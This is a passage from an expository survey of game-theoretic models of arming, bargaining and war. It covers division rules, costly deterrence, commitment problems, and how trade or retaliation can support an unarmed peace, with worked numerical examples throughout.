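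The rules use two reference points for each side, its disagreement point and its ideal payoff. A side's ideal payoff is the most it could get if the other side received just enough to keep it from fighting. Under split-the-surplus, both sides gain the same amount over their disagreement points. Under equal sacrifice, both give up the same amount from their ideal payoffs. The third rule, which Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed in 1975, gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could have made.

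Suppose A and B have 100 units of goods to divide, and each side values goods by their square root. A war would destroy nothing, the winner would take everything, and A would have a 60 percent chance of winning. War is therefore worth 6 to A (60 percent of 10) and 4 to B. Under split-the-surplus, A gets 64 units, worth 8, and B gets 36, worth 6, so each gains 2 compared with war.

The other two rules use each side's ideal payoff. B would accept as little as 16 units, since their square root is 4, which would leave A with 84. A would accept 36, which would leave B with 64. Taking square roots, the ideal payoffs are about 9.2 for A and 8 for B. Equal sacrifice gives A 58 units, which puts each side's payoff about 1.5 below its ideal. Kalai–Smorodinsky gives A about 61.

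With even odds, A would get 50 units under all three rules. Raising its chance of winning to 60 percent therefore brings it 14 more units under split-the-surplus, 11 under Kalai–Smorodinsky and 8 under equal sacrifice. If A and B start with 100 units of resources each and *m* is 1, these incentives lead to the following arsenals:

| Rule | Arms bought by each side | Goods each side gets |
|---|---|---|
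| Split-the-surplus | 59 | 41 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 52 | 48 |
| Equal sacrifice | 45 | 55 |

Anbarci and colleagues prove that the same order holds in their model whenever the two sides are identical. Equal sacrifice leads to the least arming and leaves both sides best off, while split-the-surplus leads to the most arming and leaves both worst off.

They trace the order to how heavily each rule relies on the disagreement point. Under split-the-surplus, A's arms count directly. When A's chance of winning rises from 50 to 60 percent, its disagreement payoff rises from 5 to 6 and B's falls from 5 to 4, so the gap between them grows by 2. Under equal sacrifice, arms matter only through the ideal payoffs. B's weaker position frees another 9 units for A's ideal outcome, but these add only about 0.5 to A's ideal payoff because A would already have had 75 units. B's ideal payoff falls by about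 0.7, so the gap between the ideal payoffs grows by less than 1.2.

Split-the-surplus was the better of the two rules in the earlier example, where it cut arming from 50 units to 33. Here A and B buy 59 units under that rule, more than the 50 they would buy if they divided the goods by the odds but fewer than the 67 they would buy for a war. The results differ because peace in the earlier example saved goods from destruction, and A and B could share those savings equally whatever the odds, whereas here they settle to avoid a gamble. A, which is already ahead, needs more goods than B to gain the same satisfaction, so the rule gives it an even larger share than its odds.

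When the rivals are very different, each side may do best under a different rule. In numerical tests with unequal rivals, Anbarci and colleagues found that equal sacrifice lost its advantage only when the differences were substantial. Neither of the other two rules was ever best for both sides.

Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2017), in *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, add trade and find that some rules can then eliminate arming. In their model, two countries contest a resource, use it to make different goods, and trade those goods, but a war would end the trade. The rules they consider include the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over war.

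Under the equal-sacrifice rule, countries don't arm if trade at least doubles what a country gets from half of the resource. Neither country would then want the whole resource, because the other would have nothing left to trade. Each country's ideal payoff comes from the division it would choose for itself, and arms don't affect that choice.

Split-the-surplus can also leave both countries unarmed, but only if trade multiplies the value by between two and four, and even then they may arm. Below that range, a country gains by arming against an unarmed rival and taking nearly everything. Above it, a country again gains by arming, because the rule leaves its unarmed rival with enough to trade. Under the Nash solution, the countries always buy some arms. Whenever all three rules lead to arming, the countries arm more under the Nash solution than under equal sacrifice, but less than under split-the-surplus.

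### Threats that cost nothing unless carried out

Bargaining theorists had studied disagreement points that the parties choose long before this work. The best-known model is in Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), which extended his earlier theory of bargaining to situations with threats. As *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) describes the game, each player chooses what it will do if there is no agreement, and the two then receive the Nash bargaining solution calculated from those choices.

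Suppose A and B have 100 units of goods to divide. Each would get 25 if the talks failed, and they split the surplus equally, so each gets 50. Now A threatens to wreck a canal that both use if there is no deal, which would leave A with 20 and B with 10. The surplus is now 70, so A gets 55 and B gets 45. A has gained 5 units by threatening to do something that would hurt itself too. If B can make the same kind of threat, what each would get without a deal drops to 5, and each side gets 50 again. No goods are lost, because neither side carries out its threat.

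Arms differ from this kind of threat because A and B pay for them whether or not they fight. An arms race between equals also ends in an even split, but of a smaller total. Anbarci and colleagues point out that the parties in Nash's model can change only the disagreement point, whereas in their own model buying arms also changes the set of possible deals.

Theorists can say that one rule is better than another for both sides because the rule affects how many goods there are to divide. If the goods were fixed, a rule that gave A more would have to give B less, and theorists could only argue about which rule was more reasonable.

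Free threats have their own problem: the side that makes them may not carry them out. After the talks fail, A has no reason to wreck the canal and lose 5 units. Abreu and Pearce find in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the parties deal with each other repeatedly than in Nash's one-off game. Most real arsenals probably involve both kinds of threat, since a country has to pay for its missiles but can change what it threatens to do with them almost for free.

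### Who could make rivals adopt a better rule?

If A and B were equal rivals and could choose a division rule before arming, both would want one that gave arms little influence. But no court exists to impose such a rule, and if A has armed more heavily by the time talks open, A will want a rule that rewards arms.

Anbarci and colleagues' answer is norms. Their paper opens with Article 9 of the Japanese constitution, which renounces war and the threat of force, followed by news reports of governments and editorial writers objecting to threats. They observe that people commonly condemn explicit threats while "everybody arms". They take no position on whether this is hypocrisy, but suggest that it may still be useful. When diplomats say that threats have no place in a negotiation, they may be helping to sustain a norm that reduces the influence of arms on the deal, and so everyone's reason to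 buy them.

Skaperdas relates this to a dispute in international relations. Realists hold that military power overwhelmingly determines how states fare, while constructivists emphasize shared social and cultural norms. He argues that the two views are compatible because military power determines which deals both sides prefer to war, and norms can help them choose among these deals, of which there are usually many.

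The square-root example supports him up to a point. With its 60 percent chance of winning, A would prefer the 64 units it gets under split-the-surplus to the 58 it gets under equal sacrifice. But it can't credibly threaten to fight over the difference, because war is worth only as much to it as getting 36 units for sure. So a low-arming norm has to hold up against hard bargaining by the side with more arms, but it doesn't require either side to accept a deal that is worse than war.

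The argument includes no account of how such a norm would start and no evidence that one has ever reduced arming. Anbarci and colleagues assume that both sides know the rule in advance and will follow it, and their examples from diplomacy show only that people object to threats. Garfinkel and Skaperdas think that diplomacy and politics could take over much of the role of arms if the parties widely accept the relevant norms and institutions, but they expect guns to remain as a last resort. In the forum post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, Diffractor proposes "kinder fallback points" for when talks fail, but asks readers to treat the problem of finding better rules as open.

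A norm for dividing the prize will work less well when rivals are unequal in strength. In one version of Schaller and Skaperdas's model, one side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the weaker side makes the offer, the stronger almost always prefers to commit to fighting in advance. A rule that ignores strength may therefore lead the stronger side to reject talks before they begin.

An even split regardless of arms would save the most, but it has to pass the same test. Suppose that 80 percent of the goods would survive a war and that A has one unit of arms while B has none. A would expect about 159 units from attacking and only 99.5 from an even split, so the rule would collapse. If less than half of the goods would survive, A would do better with the split even if it were certain to win, and neither side would have a reason to arm. But this assumes that conquering an unarmed rival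 is as destructive as fighting an armed one, which seems unlikely. B may need some arms to make a war destructive enough that A would respect the rule.

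## How to test whether an armed peace lasts

So far, A and B have met only once, but most rivals deal with each other repeatedly and pay for arms before each new deal. If the winner of a decisive war never needs arms again, fighting once may cost less than keeping an armed peace indefinitely.

Suppose A and B each put 50 of their 100 units into arms every year and divide the remaining 100 units of goods equally. Each gets 50 units a year while the peace lasts. Suppose also that a war would permanently destroy 20 percent of what the two sides can make, and that the loser would disappear. The winner would have 160 units a year and nobody to arm against. At even odds, each side would get an average of 80 units a year from war. Rivals who care about the distant future as much as the present would therefore fight, unless a war destroyed a larger share of what they can make than the half they put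 into arms in peacetime.

President Dwight Eisenhower considered this kind of trade-off in a 1953 letter to his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles. He seems to have believed that the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but he worried that the cost of deterrence, if it continued indefinitely, "would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. The United States never attacked the Soviet Union, and both countries kept paying for their arsenals for almost four more decades.

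### How many arms it takes to deter an attack

In Powell's *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy*, two states play a game with no last period. In each period, they divide their resources between arms and consumption, and either can attack. Only consumption has value in itself. In peacetime, each state keeps what it doesn't spend on arms, so a bigger arsenal can't win it a larger share of resources. States therefore arm only to win or deter a war.

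Testing whether such a peace lasts means comparing two payoffs for each side: what it gets by living with the current arsenals for ever, and what it would expect if it armed for war and attacked. A simplified version of the model, with the running example's numbers, shows how this works. If each side has *G* units of arms, a side that keeps the peace consumes *R* − *G* in every period. Each period counts λ times as much as the one before, so the whole stream is worth

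(*R* − *G*) / (1 − λ)

If the side instead raises its arms to *H* and attacks, it consumes *R* − *H* during the war. With probability *p*, it then controls everything that survives, in every later period, and needs no more arms. The attack is worth

(*R* − *H*) + *p* × φ × 2*R* × λ / (1 − λ)

The attacker picks the *H* that maximizes this. The calculation assumes the attacker can do so before the other side responds.

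Suppose *m* is 1, λ is 0.5, so that a steady income is worth twice a single period's, and 70 percent of resources would survive a war. With 2 units of arms each, peace is worth 196 to each side. But if A raised its arsenal to about 15 units and attacked, it would have an 88 percent chance of winning and an expected payoff of about 209. With 6 units each, peace is worth 188. A's best attack then takes 23 units, succeeds 79 percent of the time and is also worth 188, so 6 units each is the smallest arsenal that deters an attack.

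| Share that would survive a war (φ) | Arms each side needs for deterrence | Value of peace to each side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 200 |
| 0.6 | 1.1 | 198 |
| 0.7 | 6.0 | 188 |
| 0.75 | 16.7 | 167 |
| More than 0.75 | No amount is enough | – |

In the last row, no amount of arms spending deters an attack. Larger arsenals make an attack less likely to succeed, but they also reduce consumption in every period of peace, so each side has less to lose by starting a war. Past a certain point, the second effect outweighs the first.

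Powell proves that when the states can stay at peace, one peaceful outcome is better for both than any other. The states can reach it with strategies that respond only to the current situation, so this peace doesn't depend on threats to punish a rival for past actions. The states still have to spend resources on arms in every period, because a side that stopped arming would tempt its rival to attack.

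Six units is far less than the 50 that A and B bought when bargaining over a common pool. Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* combines the two reasons to arm, which are to deter attack and to win better terms on disputed issues. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe extend that model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* and explain how the two reasons fit together. Because arms also improve a state's terms, states have a reason to buy more than deterrence requires. By cooperating, they can cut their spending to the lowest level that still deters an attack. Below that level, the war constraint fails and one side would rearm and attack.

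Fearon treats the spending that remains as a measure of the costs of anarchy. The two examples aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that cooperation could perhaps cut A's and B's arms from 50 units each to somewhere near 6. It could not cut them to zero unless a war would be ruinous even for an attacker who was sure to win.

### When war beats a series of deals

In Powell's model, states stay at peace by leaving each other alone. Garfinkel and Skaperdas asked in a 2000 paper whether peace would last between rivals who repeatedly negotiate over the same goods. Their handbook survey gives a simpler two-period version.

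In each period, 200 units of goods become available without anyone making them, and the rivals pay for their arms separately. They choose their arms, then either fight or split the surplus. They can make a deal about the current period's goods, but nobody would enforce a contract about future arms. If they fight in the first period, the loser disappears. The damage carries over, so the winner gets only the goods that survive in each period.

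The rivals have to work backward from the second period to predict the first. If they have not fought by the second period, they face a one-off negotiation, with no later period to fight over, and they settle. Each buys φ*mR*/2 units of arms, gets *R* = 100 units of goods, and has *R*(1 − φ*m*/2) left. With *m* = 1 and φ = 0.9, each buys 45 units of arms and has 55 units left.

Now go back to the first period, and suppose that the rivals are equally armed. They have already paid for these arms, so the expense is the same whether they fight or settle, and it drops out of the comparison. A settlement gives each side half of today's goods and a second armed deal tomorrow:

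*R* + λ*R*(1 − φ*m*/2)

A war gives each side an even chance of everything that survives in both periods:

φ*R*(1 + λ)

War is better for both when the second amount is larger than the first. Collecting the terms with φ on one side gives

φ > (1 + λ) / (1 + λ + λ*m*/2)

With *m* and λ equal to 1, the right-hand side is 2/2.5, or 0.8, so the rivals prefer war if more than 80 percent of the goods would survive it. If 90 percent would survive, settling is worth 155 to each side (100 now and 55 later) and fighting is worth 180. If 70 percent would survive, settling is worth 165 and fighting 140.

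| Weight on the future (λ) | War preferred above this φ, if *m* = 0.5 | War preferred above this φ, if *m* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

More decisive arms (a higher *m*) make war more attractive, even though the two sides remain equally likely to win. The rivals would spend more on arms before the second deal, so removing the opponent saves more. If war destroys nothing, they always prefer to fight, because war ends the spending on arms.

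The prospect of a war increases arming in the first period, though. The winner would take two periods' goods, so with φ = 0.9 and *m* = λ = 1, rivals who expect to fight buy 90 units of arms each, twice what they would buy for a war over one period's goods. After arming, each expects to end up with 90 units over the two periods, out of the 200 it could have had if nobody had armed or fought.

Much depends on the assumption that victory ends the need for arms. Suppose 85 percent of the goods would survive a war, so that fighting is worth 170 to each side and settling is worth 157.5. If the winner had to spend more than 25 units on an occupying army, or on defence against a third party, both sides would prefer to settle. Each has an even chance of winning, so spending 25 units after a victory would lower the expected value of fighting by 12.5, to 157.5. Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that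 their argument also works if the loser survives but comes out of the war weak enough.

When the rivals are unequally armed, war can break out even below the threshold. Suppose 70 percent of the goods would survive a war and A is so far ahead in the first period that it is certain to win. War is then worth 280 units to A. Peace is worth at most 265, because B can offer no more than all 200 units in the first period, and A would be left with 65 in the second, when the two would arm again as equals. A therefore attacks. Another 20 units for A in the second period would make peace better for both, but B would have no reason to keep a promise to hand them over, which is Fearon's commitment problem.

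Garfinkel and Skaperdas group their explanation with Fearon's and with Powell's later work on commitment. The inability to commit can lead to war through a rapid shift in power, as in the example with B's offer. It can also lead to war without such a shift, if two equal rivals add up the arms they would have to buy under an endless series of fair deals and decide that they would rather fight.

### Why caring about the future can make peace harder

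In models of repeated games, two parties usually find it easier to cooperate the more they care about the future, because the threat of retaliation then deters cheating more strongly. Social scientists have applied this reasoning to norms and institutions since Robert Axelrod's work in the 1980s.

It relies on the cheated party surviving to punish the cheater. A decisive war leaves nobody to punish the winner and makes the future part of the prize, so raising λ makes an attack more attractive. In the two-period model, the rivals tolerate a more destructive war as λ rises, and lengthening the future has a similar effect. If the second period stands for a future worth ten times as much as the present, the threshold with *m* = 1 drops from 80 percent to about 69 percent.

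Even when peace survives, it can become more expensive. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that Powell, and separately Skaperdas and Syropoulos, found that a longer view of the future can increase the incentive to arm. The same happens in the deterrence example. If 60 percent of resources would survive a war, each side needs 1.1 units of arms when λ is 0.5, 3.3 when λ is 0.7, and 13.3 when λ is 0.8, while above 0.8 no arsenal is large enough.

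Whether patience helps or harms peace depends on whether an attack can permanently remove the other side. A country with nuclear missiles hidden in submarines can punish an attacker even after losing its cities. Patience may still help keep the peace against such an opponent, but it probably doesn't between rivals who could finish each other off in one campaign.

### Costly peace as a cause of war

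Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, turns this reasoning into a general explanation for war. If peace costs more than war, the two sides together expect less from peace than from fighting, so no division of the goods can satisfy both. In the early bargaining models, only fighting has costs, so this cannot happen, and researchers have to explain war by private information or a shift in power.

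Applying the test means adding up everything that war and peace would each destroy. The losses from war include any peacetime losses that would continue afterwards, such as spending on the occupying army in the earlier example. The losses from peace include spending on arms, but Coe also counts the harm from sanctions, which outsiders may impose for as long as a government stays in power, and the output that can be lost when one side takes so much of what the other makes that the victim produces less. Coe uses these two additional losses to explain the civil conflicts in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War and the American War of Independence.

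The main test case for the arming explanation is the war between the United States and Iraq that began in 2003. Coe argues that the war arose from the cost of maintaining the balance of power between them after the Gulf War, and that this explanation fits the facts better than the usual ones. The claim is hard to settle because it depends on the costs that leaders expected. A war that turned out to be ruinous may still have looked cheaper than another decade of containment. Uncertainty about weapons can also cause wars. Another chapter of the same dissertation, written with Muhammet Bas, models how a state that can't clearly observe a rival's nuclear programme may start a preventive war by mistake.

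Coe concludes that some wars improve welfare relative to peace. This means only that the participants expect war to leave them better off than the armed peace available to them. Coe acknowledges that they would do better still if they could stop arming, so the question is again why they can't. Costly peace is therefore best understood as a form of the commitment problem, in which the promise that rivals need and can't make is about future arms.

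### When attackers have the advantage

Bressler and colleagues find that states' welfare follows a U-shape as attackers gain an advantage, first falling and then, beyond a certain point, rising. This differs from the long-held view in political science that the world is more dangerous when attacking is easier than defending, because attacks are more likely to succeed, states fear being the second to strike, and a state that arms for its own protection looks more threatening to its neighbours. Bressler and colleagues do agree that states are best off when defence is much easier.

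The model multiplies an attacker's arms by a number that represents its advantage. If the number is 3, an attacker with as many arms as the defender wins 75 percent of the time. If the number is one third, the attacker needs three times as many arms as the defender for an even chance. The table applies this to the deterrence example, with λ = 0.5 and 70 percent of resources surviving a war. When both sides attack at once, each is equally likely to get the attacker's advantage.

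| Value of an attacker's arms relative to a defender's | Outcome | Arms bought by each side | Value to each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Peace | 2.1 | 196 |
| 1 | Peace | 6.0 | 188 |
| 1.25 | Peace | 14.3 | 171 |
| 1.5 | War | 33.6 | 136 |
| 3 | War | 26.3 | 144 |
| 9 | War | 12.6 | 157 |

In the first three rows, a greater advantage for attackers makes peace more expensive because each side needs more arms to deter the other. Just above 1.25, no arsenal is enough to deter an attack, and the rivals fight. They are worst off at this point because they arm heavily and also bear the losses of war.

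Further down the table, the rivals still fight but spend less on arms, because the size of an arsenal matters less than who gets to attack. Between evenly matched sides with no advantage for attackers, a side that adds 10 percent to its arms raises its chance of winning from 50 to 52.4 percent. If an attacker's arms count nine times as much as the defender's, the same addition raises the attacker's chance only from 90 to 90.8 percent. Arms spending falls in this way only if the rivals care enough about the present. Perfectly patient states would spend everything they had on winning, whatever the attacker's advantage.

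Bressler and colleagues give a second reason for the upturn. In the fullest version of their model, a war is a series of operations, and a strong advantage for attackers makes it likely to end after a few of them, so it destroys less. A large enough shift towards attackers can then leave states better off than they were in a heavily armed peace, because it leads to a quick war that ends the need for arms. The table leaves out the effect of shorter wars by fixing the destruction at 30 percent, and in it every war is worse for states than even the most expensive peace.

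The historical examples are the warring states periods of Japan and China. In Japan, warlords could not easily conquer and hold large territories, and the fighting lasted more than a century. New weapons and better military organization then allowed three successive leaders to unify the country, and the long peace of the Edo period followed. In China, the state of Qin used better siege technology to conquer all its rivals in nine years. These cases fit the argument, but in both the conqueror succeeded and the new state kept order.

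Leaders have often expected such a victory and been wrong. Bressler and colleagues mention Japan's invasion of Korea in 1592, Austria-Hungary's invasion of Serbia in 1914, Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq's invasion of Iran in 1980, all of which turned into wars of attrition. A ruler who overestimates the attacker's advantage may give up a tolerable peace for the worst outcome in the table. The payoffs also count only states' resources, not deaths, and the war in Korea killed at least hundreds of thousands of people. Bressler and colleagues add that federating by agreement is better than conquest, since it also ends the need to arm, but without a war.

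## Whether rivals can keep an unarmed peace without an enforcer

A few countries seem to have neither an army nor anyone above them to enforce promises, as A and B would if they kept an unarmed peace without federating. *Self-enforcing peace agreements that preserve the status quo* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2021) cites a 2015 count in which 26 of 196 countries, including Costa Rica and Iceland, had no army. But seven of the 26 have a treaty with a country that protects them, which comes close to having an enforcer.

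If A and B meet only once and divide their goods by their odds of winning, they won't stay unarmed, because a single unit of arms would win A nearly everything. B's best reply to that one unit is to buy about 13, A's best reply to 13 is 38, and B's best reply to 38 is 49. One step later they are back at 50 each. Even a hundredth of a unit would start this process, so a very small hidden force would break the agreement.

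### Staying unarmed for fear of retaliation

Rivals who meet again and again can threaten each other with a future arms race. Suppose that A and B each stay unarmed as long as the other does, and that if either ever arms, both go back to 50 units of arms for good. Keeping the peace gives A 100 units of goods in every period. Cheating gives it almost 200 once and 50 in every later period, so A gains 100 now and loses 50 in each period after that. All the later periods together count λ/(1 − λ) times as much as the present one, and A therefore keeps the peace if

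50 × λ/(1 − λ) ≥ 100

which means that λ must be at least two thirds.

The threat works better when the arms race would be more wasteful. If arms are very decisive (*m* = 2), armed peace is worth 33 units per period, and a λ of 0.6 is enough. If arms are less decisive (*m* = 0.5), armed peace is worth 67 units, and λ has to be at least 0.75.

B must also react quickly. If A could take everything for two periods before B had its own arsenal, λ would have to be at least 0.82. For five periods, it would have to be at least 0.92. If B could see A's arms and match them before A used them, A would gain nothing by cheating.

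Finally, the peace depends on B being able to survive a first attack. Suppose A can eliminate B in one attack, which destroys 70 percent of the current period's goods but does no lasting damage. A then gets 60 units in the current period and 200 in every later one, instead of 100 in each. A gains from attacking if λ is above 0.29, so greater patience makes an attack more attractive, as it did between armed rivals.

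Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens (2023), in *The Elusive Quest for Disarmed Peace*, use this reversal to explain why disarmament is so rare. In the plain repeated game, patient states can stay unarmed, and competent diplomats should find that outcome. Caro-Burnett and his co-authors thought it too easy to blame every arms race on bad diplomacy, so they assume that diplomacy never fails, meaning that states never settle for an outcome if another equilibrium would be better for both. They then add an occasional chance for the winner of a war to eliminate the loser at a fixed cost.

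If elimination is permanent, very patient states arm heavily and fight at the first opportunity. If the loser eventually recovers, as Napoleon did after his exile on Elba, the model can produce cycles of peace, war and temporary defeat. Moderately patient states can still cooperate if eliminating a rival costs enough.

Sudden changes in the stakes can also lead rivals to arm again. If this period's goods were worth three times the usual amount, cheating would gain A 300 units, and λ would have to be 0.86 instead of 0.67. Caro-Burnett and colleagues find that states may then need to arm for a while to keep the peace, resulting in an arms race without a war. Their historical example of rising stakes is the Suez Canal, whose growing importance helped cause the crisis of 1956.

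In Garfinkel's 1990 model, nations divide their output among consumption, peaceful investment and the military. Threats of retaliation generally fail to bring disarmament. Military spending can rise and fall with the economy, in a pattern that depends on whether governments are cooperating or acting opportunistically. This suggests a practical difficulty for any agreement based on retaliation, since a rival whose military budget has grown may not be cheating.

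### Agreements that leave each side with its own goods

In the 2021 model by Garfinkel and Syropoulos, the rivals meet only once, so neither can retaliate later. They also do not bargain. In peace, each side keeps what it made, so arms are useful only if there is a war.

The two sides can talk before each decides, at the same time, how many arms to buy and whether to declare war. There is peace only if both choose it. War is always an equilibrium, because if one side expects the other to arm and attack, it should arm too. Unarmed peace is also an equilibrium only if neither side can gain by secretly buying a few arms and attacking.

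If everything A and B make can be seized, equal rivals can stay unarmed only if a war would destroy at least half of the goods. The same condition applies when the goods are split evenly regardless of arms.

Keeping some goods out of an attacker's reach makes this condition easier to meet. If only half of each side's goods are exposed, a successful attacker ends up with the surviving share, φ, of its own 100 units and B's 50 exposed units. That is 150φ, compared with 100 under peace, so the peace can hold if a war would destroy at least a third of the goods.

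| Share of each side's goods that is exposed | Share a war must destroy for equal rivals to stay unarmed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 20% | 17% |

The table assumes that war damages safe and exposed goods equally. If war damages only exposed goods, it must destroy half of them to deter A from attacking, however few there are. A's safe goods are then worth the same to A in war and peace, so they give it no reason to avoid war.

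Whether an unarmed peace can last depends heavily on the order of moves. In an earlier model by Beviá and Corchón, the rivals first choose openly between war and peace and arm afterwards, so neither can surprise an unarmed opponent. Both would then arm for any war, so even one that destroyed nothing would leave A and B with only 50 units each, and they would easily prefer peace. When the rivals make both choices simultaneously, the possibility of a surprise attack threatens peace, even though both would much prefer peace to an openly declared war.

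#### Unequal resources

Unequal resources make unarmed peace harder to keep, and the poorer side breaks it. If A and B have 200 units between them, all goods are exposed, and 40 percent would survive a war, an attacker ends up with 80 units whatever it started with. The peace just holds when A has 120 units and B has 80, but if A has 130 and B has 70, B attacks because it would gain 10 units.

In models where the rivals bargain over a common pool, the richer side tends to be the aggressor. Garfinkel and Syropoulos note that their model can also produce this result if the larger country's output is much safer than its neighbour's, and they give Russia and Ukraine as an example.

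The richer side can sometimes secure peace by giving the poorer side part of its wealth. Suppose A has 150 units and B has 50, and 40 percent of the total again survives a war. If A gives B 30 units before any war, B has 80 and no longer gains by attacking, so B doesn't have to promise anything. A keeps 120 units, while a war in which both sides armed would have been worth only 20 to it.

A gift can't help if war would destroy so little that even equal rivals would arm. In other cases, the gift needed may be larger than the richer side is willing to give. Suppose half of all goods are safe, war destroys 55 percent of the exposed goods and nothing else, and A has 195 units while B has 5. A would have to give B 85 units to keep it peaceful, leaving A with 110. A expects about 121 from a war, so it would rather fight.

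#### Can a tiny force do that much damage?

Like the even split, an unarmed peace depends on the doubtful assumption that conquering an unarmed rival is as destructive as fighting an armed one. Garfinkel and Syropoulos respond with a version of the model in which both sides start with old weapons that cost nothing to keep.

Suppose that A and B each have 20 units of arms in storage and that all goods are exposed. For its best attack, A must now turn 29 units of goods into 29 more units of arms, and the attack succeeds only 71 percent of the time. Peace without new arms holds if a war would destroy at least 18 percent of the goods.

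This makes the assumption about destruction much more believable, but the result is a very cheap armed peace, and it depends on the weapons already existing. Garfinkel and Syropoulos expect that rivals who had to choose their stockpiles would probably randomize, so the problem of how much to arm would return at an earlier stage.

### When a rival would rather rule out a deal

Many explanations of war since Fearon rely on the idea that rivals can't commit to how they will act in the future. *Problems of Commitment in Arming and War* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2018) shows that war can break out even between rivals with no future to consider, if they can't sign a binding contract on arms and one of them can commit itself to fight.

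Suppose A has 140 units of resources, B has 60, and all goods are exposed to seizure. The winner of a fight keeps all its own goods but destroys half of the loser's goods in seizing them. If the rivals expect a deal that divides the goods by their odds of winning a fight, each puts 50 units of resources into arms and ends up with 50 units of goods, as in the paradox of power.

If they expect a war, B has less reason to arm, because most of what it could win belongs to A and would lose half its value. B buys 38 units of arms and A buys 47. A expects about 58 units of goods, more than it would get from the deal, while B expects only 31.

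Once they have armed for war, though, A would rather settle, because a deal would then give it 64. B can foresee this and will arm for a deal from the start. A therefore has to rule out a deal before either side arms. Garfinkel and Syropoulos suggest that it could publicly refuse to negotiate, restrict communication or put a hawk in charge of foreign policy.

In Schaller and Skaperdas's model, the strong side also wanted to rule out talks, but because fighting costs discouraged the weaker side from arming. Here, A wants to rule them out because war damages captured goods. If war also destroyed more than about 13 percent of everything else, A would prefer the deal.

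A binding contract on arms would remove A's reason to fight. With no arms, the rivals would have 200 units to divide, and both would prefer any division that gave A more than 58 and B more than 31. If rivals can bind themselves to fight but not to stay unarmed, they may be worse off than if they could make no binding promises.

In this model, the poorer side may be able to secure peace by giving resources to the richer side, the reverse of the gift in the 2021 model. If B hands over 26 of its 60 units, it puts the remaining 34 into arms and produces no goods that a war could damage. A then gets 69 units from either a deal or a war. B gets about 48 units from the deal, compared with the 31 it expected from fighting.

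### When trade keeps the peace

People have long argued that countries that trade with each other have too much to lose from war. Statistical tests have given mixed results. Oneal and Russett found that economic interdependence makes war less likely, while Barbieri found no significant relationship.

In their trade paper, revised in March 2025, Garfinkel and Syropoulos let countries choose how much to arm, a choice that most versions of the argument leave out. Two countries contest a resource over two periods. Each can turn its share into a product that only it knows how to make, and both do better with a mix of the two products. In each period they arm, then either divide the resource according to their arms and trade, or fight. A war ends trade for good and may destroy part of the resource, but the winner controls whatever is left and doesn't need to arm in the second period.

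Equal countries can stay unarmed only if trade at least doubles what each could get from its half of the resource, as under the equal-sacrifice rule. Only the loss of trade can discourage a country from arming slightly and claiming nearly all of the resource. The country can make this claim in negotiations without fighting, so making war more destructive wouldn't discourage it.

Armed peace needs less trade than unarmed peace. The table applies the model to two rivals, A and B, with 100 units each. It assumes that 90 percent of resources would survive a war and that the second period counts as much as the first. Values are averages per period.

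| How much trade adds to what equal rivals get | Arms bought by each side in armed peace | Value of armed peace | Value of a surprise buildup and attack | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 50 | 75 | War |
| 19% | 44 | 66 | 80 | War |
| 54% | 38 | 96 | 86 | Armed peace |
| 100% | 33 | 133 | 91 | Unarmed peace, worth 200 |

In the second row, trade is valuable but doesn't prevent war. Armed peace is worth 66 to each side and a war that both have prepared for is worth 45, so both would prefer the peace. But if A expects B to arm only for peace, A can arm more heavily, attack and expect 80. B can do the same, so they end up with the war.

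Very unequal rivals could keep an armed peace with the same gains from trade. Suppose that A has 190 units and B has 10. B puts everything into arms and A puts in about 30 units. A gets about 131 from peace and 128 from attacking, while B gets about 54 from peace and 41 from attacking. B has too few resources to build a large arsenal, so A can keep the peace with few arms and would save little by defeating B. Equal rivals arm the most, so each has the most to gain from a final victory. An even division of resources can therefore undermine armed peace, even though it helps unarmed peace.

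If war is destructive enough, armed peace holds even without gains from trade. When both periods count equally, this requires that no more than about 60 percent of resources would survive a war. If the second period counts half as much as the first, the limit rises to about 71 percent. Within these limits, trade affects only whether and how much the rivals arm.

Whether rivals can stay unarmed depends heavily on what a conqueror can take. In the trade paper, the winner gets the land or oil but not the loser's know-how, so it can no longer get the loser's product. The 2021 paper by Garfinkel and Syropoulos includes a version in which the winner seizes finished goods and can consume both kinds. In that version, if war destroys nothing, equal rivals stay unarmed only if at least three quarters of their goods are safe from seizure, even when the gains from trade are enormous.

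Garfinkel and Syropoulos point out that war becomes more attractive if the winner can go on trading with a neutral country. The neutral country could help keep the peace by threatening to cut off trade with whoever attacks, but it would then be acting as a kind of enforcer.

### What each kind of peace needs

| Kind of peace | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Unarmed, with each side keeping its own goods | War destroys enough, even against an unarmed rival: at least half if the rivals are equal and everything is exposed. Resources are fairly even, or the richer side can afford to make them so. Each side expects the other to stay unarmed. |
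| Unarmed, for fear of retaliation | Both sides care enough about the future. The victim can rearm quickly, and no first attack can eliminate it. The stakes don't suddenly jump. |
| Unarmed, because of trade | Trade at least doubles what equal rivals get. Resources are fairly even. A conqueror can't replace what its partner makes. |
| Armed, with a single deal | Both sides lose something by fighting once they have armed. Neither can commit itself to war beforehand. |
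| Armed, with one deal after another | The losses from war, including lost trade, outweigh what a winner would save on future arms. Neither side gains from a surprise buildup and attack. |

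## What inspection and hidden weapons do to arming

In most of the examples so far, A and B can see each other's whole arsenal before they bargain, and each knows what the other would gain from a deal or a war. They still spend half their resources on arms, even without the secrecy and suspicion that people often blame for arms races.

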